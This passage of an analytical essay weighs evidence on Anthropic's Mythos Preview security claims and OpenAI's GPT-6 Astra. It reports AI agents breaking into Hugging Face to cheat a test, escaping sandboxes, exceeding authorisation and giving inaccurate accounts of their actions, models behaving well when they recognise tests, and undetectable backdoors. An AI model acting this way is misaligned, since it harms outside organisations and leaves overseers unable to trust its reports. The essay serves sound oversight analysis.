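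The deadlines have slipped as well. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has audited the ledger several times. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that were still sealed after more than 90 days. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the 90-day limit would drop to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies these limits to flaws reported from January 2027 and lets the company adjust a deadline in extenuating circumstances. Meanwhile, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old limit.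 The extensions may well protect users, but each one makes the ledger a weaker test of Anthropic's claims.

### The 198 reviews and the value of alarm

Many critics at launch focused on the 198 of the model's reports that Anthropic had paid security contractors to review by hand. In 89% of them, the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity as the model had. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the "thousands" were an extrapolation from 198 cases.

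A sample of 198 reports is not small. If Anthropic had drawn them at random, the agreement rate for all its findings would very probably lie between 84% and 93%. But Anthropic sent its contractors the flaws that looked most severe, which is a bigger problem than the sample's size. A model may judge obvious dangers well but borderline cases badly, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not fix this.

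Critics also pointed out how much Anthropic stood to gain. Tom's Hardware argued that the company has often used alarming research to present itself as the responsible developer, which helps it sell to governments and large firms. Ottenheimer noted that it charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its public Opus model, and that it filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public. He added that several partners who vouched for the model, including Google and Nvidia, are investors in Anthropic. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and said that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

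A commercial motive weakens any statement that rests on the company's word, though it doesn't make the statement false. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the partners' agreements at first included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners had asked for and which it relaxed in May. Until then, the partners' testimony was further weakened because outsiders couldn't assume that a disappointed partner would speak up.

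### From candidate to patch

In May Anthropic also opened a public dashboard. Its first count, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list, was 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 to 680 projects:

| Stage | Findings |
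|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six security firms that Anthropic engaged judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate cannot be applied to all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic gave priority to findings that looked high or critical in severity, while the candidates include every crash or suspicion that a model produced, before any sorting. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every unreviewed one is real. The reviews can't narrow that range much unless Anthropic also sends the firms a random sample.

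They do confirm that Anthropic's models have found thousands of real flaws. The firms work for Anthropic, but a maintainer who receives a false report has reason to complain. The dashboard also counts flaws found by other Claude models, so it does not show how many Mythos Preview found. "Real" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

A patch is better evidence than a review, because it shows that a maintainer thought the flaw worth repairing. There is less of this evidence, with 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or 12%. An earlier count found 75 patches for the 530 high and critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. In June Ottenheimer compared those 75 patches with 23,019 candidates, which made the rate look worse than it was, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Many maintainers are volunteers, and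 some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Outsiders have also had trouble reconciling the published figures. In a later audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed findings in the ledger when the dashboard claimed 421. The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, which led him to doubt Anthropic's accuracy rate. Some of those may be harmless re-entries, but readers can't tell from the ledger how many. Another 18 findings had patches that were older than Anthropic's report, so the maintainers had learned of the problem some other way. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported, after discovering that many were duplicates. Anthropic behaved well in correcting its totals publicly, but earlier readers had relied on figures that were too high.

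### How serious the flaws are

Later evidence has narrowed Anthropic's claim of thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but only 62.4% to be that serious. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is still in the thousands.

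The November dashboard reports 88% exact agreement on severity across 1,868 findings, apparently a return to the launch figure. All of these findings come from the ledger, which includes only those Anthropic has reported or intends to report. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings. Those that Anthropic dropped after review can't lower the 88%, so it is weak evidence of how well the model rates everything it finds.

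Even in this favourable group, the model's "critical" label was unreliable. The model rated 302 of the flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 (56%). Across all severity levels, when the ratings differed, the model's was higher three times out of four. In all, the firms rated 189 of the 1,868 flaws critical, so the launch post's projection of over a thousand critical flaws remains unconfirmed.

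Maintainers were more sceptical than the firms. Garrity found that, among the findings both Claude and maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects' own severity rules, which Claude's ratings don't take into account. That is reasonable, but the maintainers' rules reflect how people use the software, so they are a better guide for a user deciding how worried to be.

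### Could other models have found them?

Ottenheimer lists several attempts to find the showcased flaws with cheaper models. The startup AISLE reported that all eight of the freely available models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The security firm Vidoc also succeeded with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, found the flaw with a free tool he had built.

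These results show that other models could find the flaws, but finding them before the announcement would have been harder. Anyone who repeats the search now knows which program contains a flaw and can recognise success. A model that flags the right piece of code may also flag hundreds of harmless ones, and somebody would have to check them all. Provos's work is better evidence because, according to Ottenheimer, Provos's tool also found new flaws using models the public could already buy.

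Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Mythos Preview that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked, but it put more emphasis on the new model's ability to write exploits. In one test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

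Curl, a program for transferring data, was a hard test of Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities because it had been heavily audited and its maintainers had already used several AI tools. According to Garrity, the model reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was real but of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model was better than the earlier tools. One project can't settle whether it is, since curl may have had few flaws left to find.

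Companies with access to the model have repaired far more vulnerabilities than before. Mozilla reported 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version. However, Ottenheimer counts only about three in Mozilla's public advisories. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found a wider increase, with notable organisations publishing about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's launch.

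This rise is hard to explain as publicity, because the organisations were admitting faults in their own products. But the effort spent may have contributed as much as the model did. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its gains in finding flaws may lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Those gains would still be valuable when reviewers' time is scarce, but they would fall short of the leap in finding flaws that Anthropic had announced.

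### The AI Security Institute's tests

The most independent evidence of the model's abilities comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested it directly. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

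AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Epoch AI says Anthropic had given its partners this stronger version, so the April results had understated the abilities of the model they were using.

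These tests confirm, independently of Anthropic's account, that the model can carry out long attacks on weakly protected networks. Epoch AI reached a similar view by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a wide margin of error of 3 to 13 months. AISI's results also show that Anthropic's lead was short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

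The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI had also instructed the model to attack, so the results measure ability, not whether a model would attack without permission. AISI did not check the thousands of flaws in real software.

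### Launch claims that remain open

Much of what made the launch alarming still rests on Anthropic's word. The claim about every major operating system and every major browser depended largely on exploits that the public had seen only as hashes. As of mid-July, Anthropic had not revealed what was behind any of the 15 launch hashes, though some of the deadlines for doing so had probably not yet passed. Later patches prove that Anthropic's models found flaws in Firefox's code, Linux and FreeBSD, but they don't prove that the models produced working exploits or found flaws in every major operating system and browser.

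The story of the engineers who woke up to a finished exploit is harder still to check. It matters because it suggests that people with no training could attack systems that only specialists could attack before. But Anthropic did not say how many engineers tried, how often they failed or how much the company's own tools helped. An outside evaluator could find out whether untrained people can do this by giving volunteers the model and a set of targets built for the test, and publishing only the success rate.

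Anthropic has since shown that some displays of ability in security need no secrecy. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in two methods for protecting data. One was a new digital signature scheme, and the other was a deliberately weakened form of a common encryption standard. The findings put no system in use at risk, so the company could publish the details, and cryptographers could check them without waiting for it to release the text behind a hash.

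## GPT-6 Astra: record ability and doubts about conduct

On 3 September 2026, as OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were valid, and both were records. The foundation had tested the same model with two different harnesses. A test harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

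### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based computer games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player must experiment to learn how a game works and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Before launch, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize counts actions as well as wins, because a player who understands a game needs fewer moves than one who is still guessing.

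The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface. The model can carry notes forward as it plays, but it has to decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it compacts long conversations, as OpenClaw did when it lost Summer Yue's instruction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

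| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six results. Choosing the best makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where even the worst result was 96.7%, but it matters a lot with the Standard harness, where the low reasoning setting scored 17.5%, worse than no reasoning at all.

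The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since all are tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's software around it, which is closer to what a customer buys. Many news reports mixed the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. That comparison made Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times.

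OpenAI had already complained that the Standard harness understated its models' ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction had tripled its results. If the tripling held for the games behind the 7.8%, Sol would have reached about 23%, and Astra's lead would still be large.

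With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. This efficiency is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, unlike most of the work people would give an agent.

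The scores provide almost no evidence about conduct, because a player in these games has no permissions to exceed and no one to report to. The closest evidence is in a footnote about another experiment, in which Astra could write and run its own code. The testers saw no sign that it tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment where the code ran.

OpenAI, however, printed the ARC Prize president's praise for Astra's performance on its launch page, directly above a claim that Astra was the company's "most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend. It also told customers they could delegate with greater confidence in Astra's judgement, a claim that needed evidence separate from Astra's performance.

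### What the models did without permission

OpenAI had a pressing reason to make it. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, but Astra did not. Anthropic had a similar problem. Its Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed and into outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

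On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be working offline, reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In November California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

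To find out whether Astra was better, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also reported that Astra did better than Sol across a wider set of tests of whether models respect boundaries.

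The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in its own test, in which Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supplier. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports such attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off, so these rates do not describe what an ordinary customer would see.

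Both results can be right. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the July incident, and a model may learn to avoid one kind of overstepping without learning to avoid others. Buyers would have concluded that Astra overstepped far less than Sol if they had read only OpenAI's figures, or more than four times as often if they had read only the institute's.

The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of runs. By the rule used earlier for Waymo's crashes, 100 runs without a violation are consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. At that rate, an agent would commit violations in about 30,000 of a million such tasks.

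### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

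Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model suffered less from "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A persistent agent looks for ways around obstacles that would usually stop one that gives up easily. Its user wants this when the obstacle is a bug, but not when it is a rule.

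Greater skill similarly brings both benefits and risks. OpenAI rated the released Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find unknown flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without human help. A company could use that skill to repair its own software. But if the model tries to do something it isn't allowed to do, the same skill makes it more likely to succeed.

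Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent tries to cross a boundary in one job out of 1,000 and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Over a million jobs, it would cause 50 breaches. A more able version that tried just as often but succeeded 80% of the time would cause 800. To bring the number back down to 50, it would have to try only about once in 16,000 jobs. Conduct therefore has to improve as fast as ability just to keep harm from rising.

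Misplaced trust makes this worse, because people who have seen an agent do impressive work are likely to give it more access and check it less. They then have fewer chances to catch an overstep before it does damage. As with the ring of stones in Go, a failure too rare to affect average performance can still determine how much harm a system does.

### When a model may recognise the test

Pfungst could keep Clever Hans's questioners from knowing what he was looking for, but it is harder to keep a language model from noticing that it is being tested, because test scenarios often look artificial. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It also found that models from o3 onwards reasoned more about things like whether they were being tested as training went on, even though the training was meant to improve their capabilities.

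In a 2025 study, OpenAI tried to train models not to scheme (work covertly against their developers' intentions). It worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming. Serious failures became rare but did not disappear, and the models often became more aware that they were being evaluated. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, such awareness can suppress visible scheming while leaving the model's aims unchanged. So part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing tests and behaving well during them.

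The likelihood ratio shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a certain conduct test. A badly behaved one passes 10% of the time if it takes the test for real work, but always passes if it recognises the test. Someone who starts out 70% confident of good conduct then sees one pass:

| Share of badly behaved models that can recognise the test | Confidence after one pass |
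|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 81% |
| Nine in ten | 72% |

More tests of the same kind hardly help. If half of badly behaved models can recognise such tests, that half will pass a thousand as easily as one, so the viewer's confidence can never rise above about 82%. The two eclipses posed the same problem, since one almanac could explain every correct prediction.

A failed test is still fairly strong evidence, because a model that knew it was being watched and wanted to look good would not have failed. OpenAI's findings against GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore more informative than its 0% for the earlier Astra. A model might attack a target it thinks is simulated more freely than a real one, so the UK institute's result could in principle overstate Astra's misconduct. The July break-in makes this possibility less reassuring, because agents taking a test entered systems that belonged to somebody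 else.

Testers can make scenarios more realistic, or they can study records of ordinary use, where a model is less likely to detect signs of a test. Only the developer can give access to those records.

### A limit on testing from outside

Even perfectly realistic tests could miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret signal. Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on interactive proofs came up earlier, studied backdoors with Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They proved that whoever trains a model can plant one so that a tester who can only submit inputs and look at outputs has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the unaltered one.

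The theorem assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and that digital signatures, which protect much of the internet's traffic, cannot be forged. Few experts doubt either assumption. The theorem also assumes that someone plants the backdoor deliberately, so it doesn't show that models develop perfectly hidden behaviour by accident, and it is not evidence that OpenAI or anyone else has planted a backdoor. The test recognition described above is cruder, and researchers have detected it.

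Reading the model's weights would reveal some backdoors, but perhaps not all. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under further cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor in certain simple kinds of model can stay hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. They did not prove this for large language models.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on outputs alone. No number of good answers can exclude a deliberate backdoor, so excluding one requires evidence about how the model was made, such as who could alter its training and what records the developer kept.

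### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could examine that evidence on the public's behalf. OpenAI points out that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction publicly. Other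 evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report about chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for results), including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert their developers' control, during training and in OpenAI's own daily use of them as well as in tests.

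These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

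Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing and workspace. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It took no payment for a recent study of Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that people doing this work should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

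An evaluator can refuse payment and still lack independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR also has few people to do the work, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers.

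### What evaluators have found so far

The best recent example of their work was separate from the September promises and began before them. Between August and October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. They concluded that progress was roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

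Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

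METR did publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement makes METR's agreement about the low risk more convincing, because an evaluator that would endorse anything gives readers no reason to change their minds.

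Evaluators' results have a mixed record as forecasts. METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests, and in July Sol was among the agents that broke into a company to cheat on a test. METR had correctly identified the kind of misconduct, but not how far it would go. It had also been somewhat reassured by expecting OpenAI to notice anything worse. But according to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible.

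Apollo Research compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models in an assessment that its *Scheming research* dates to 9 July, two days before the attack began. A developer can use such a comparison to judge whether a new model seems better or worse than the last one, but not to predict how often it will cause an incident once thousands of copies are at work.

### Do the companies' precautions earn trust?

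The developers can point to decisions that set back their own work. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back larger runs until 28 August while it tightened security. It stopped work with its most powerful models again in September, then gave up the October release. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

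Shelving a model is evidence of how careful a company is. Suppose a careful developer would shelve a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so shelving the model would raise someone's confidence that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 80%. A promise to be careful would be much weaker evidence, because a careless company can make the same promise without giving anything up.

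Critics reply that the companies still decide what to test, which results to act on and whom to let in. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the July attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

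Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a middle position that seems fair. He welcomes the voluntary programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also quotes terms that show its limits. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

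The shelved release gives more reason to trust OpenAI's tests than the models it sells, because it shows that the tests can catch a model that misbehaves openly. A model that detected that it was being tested and behaved well until the tests ended would have passed, and customers would now be using it. Evaluators with enough access might find such a model, but Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Unreleased internal models were involved in both the July break-in and the September escape.
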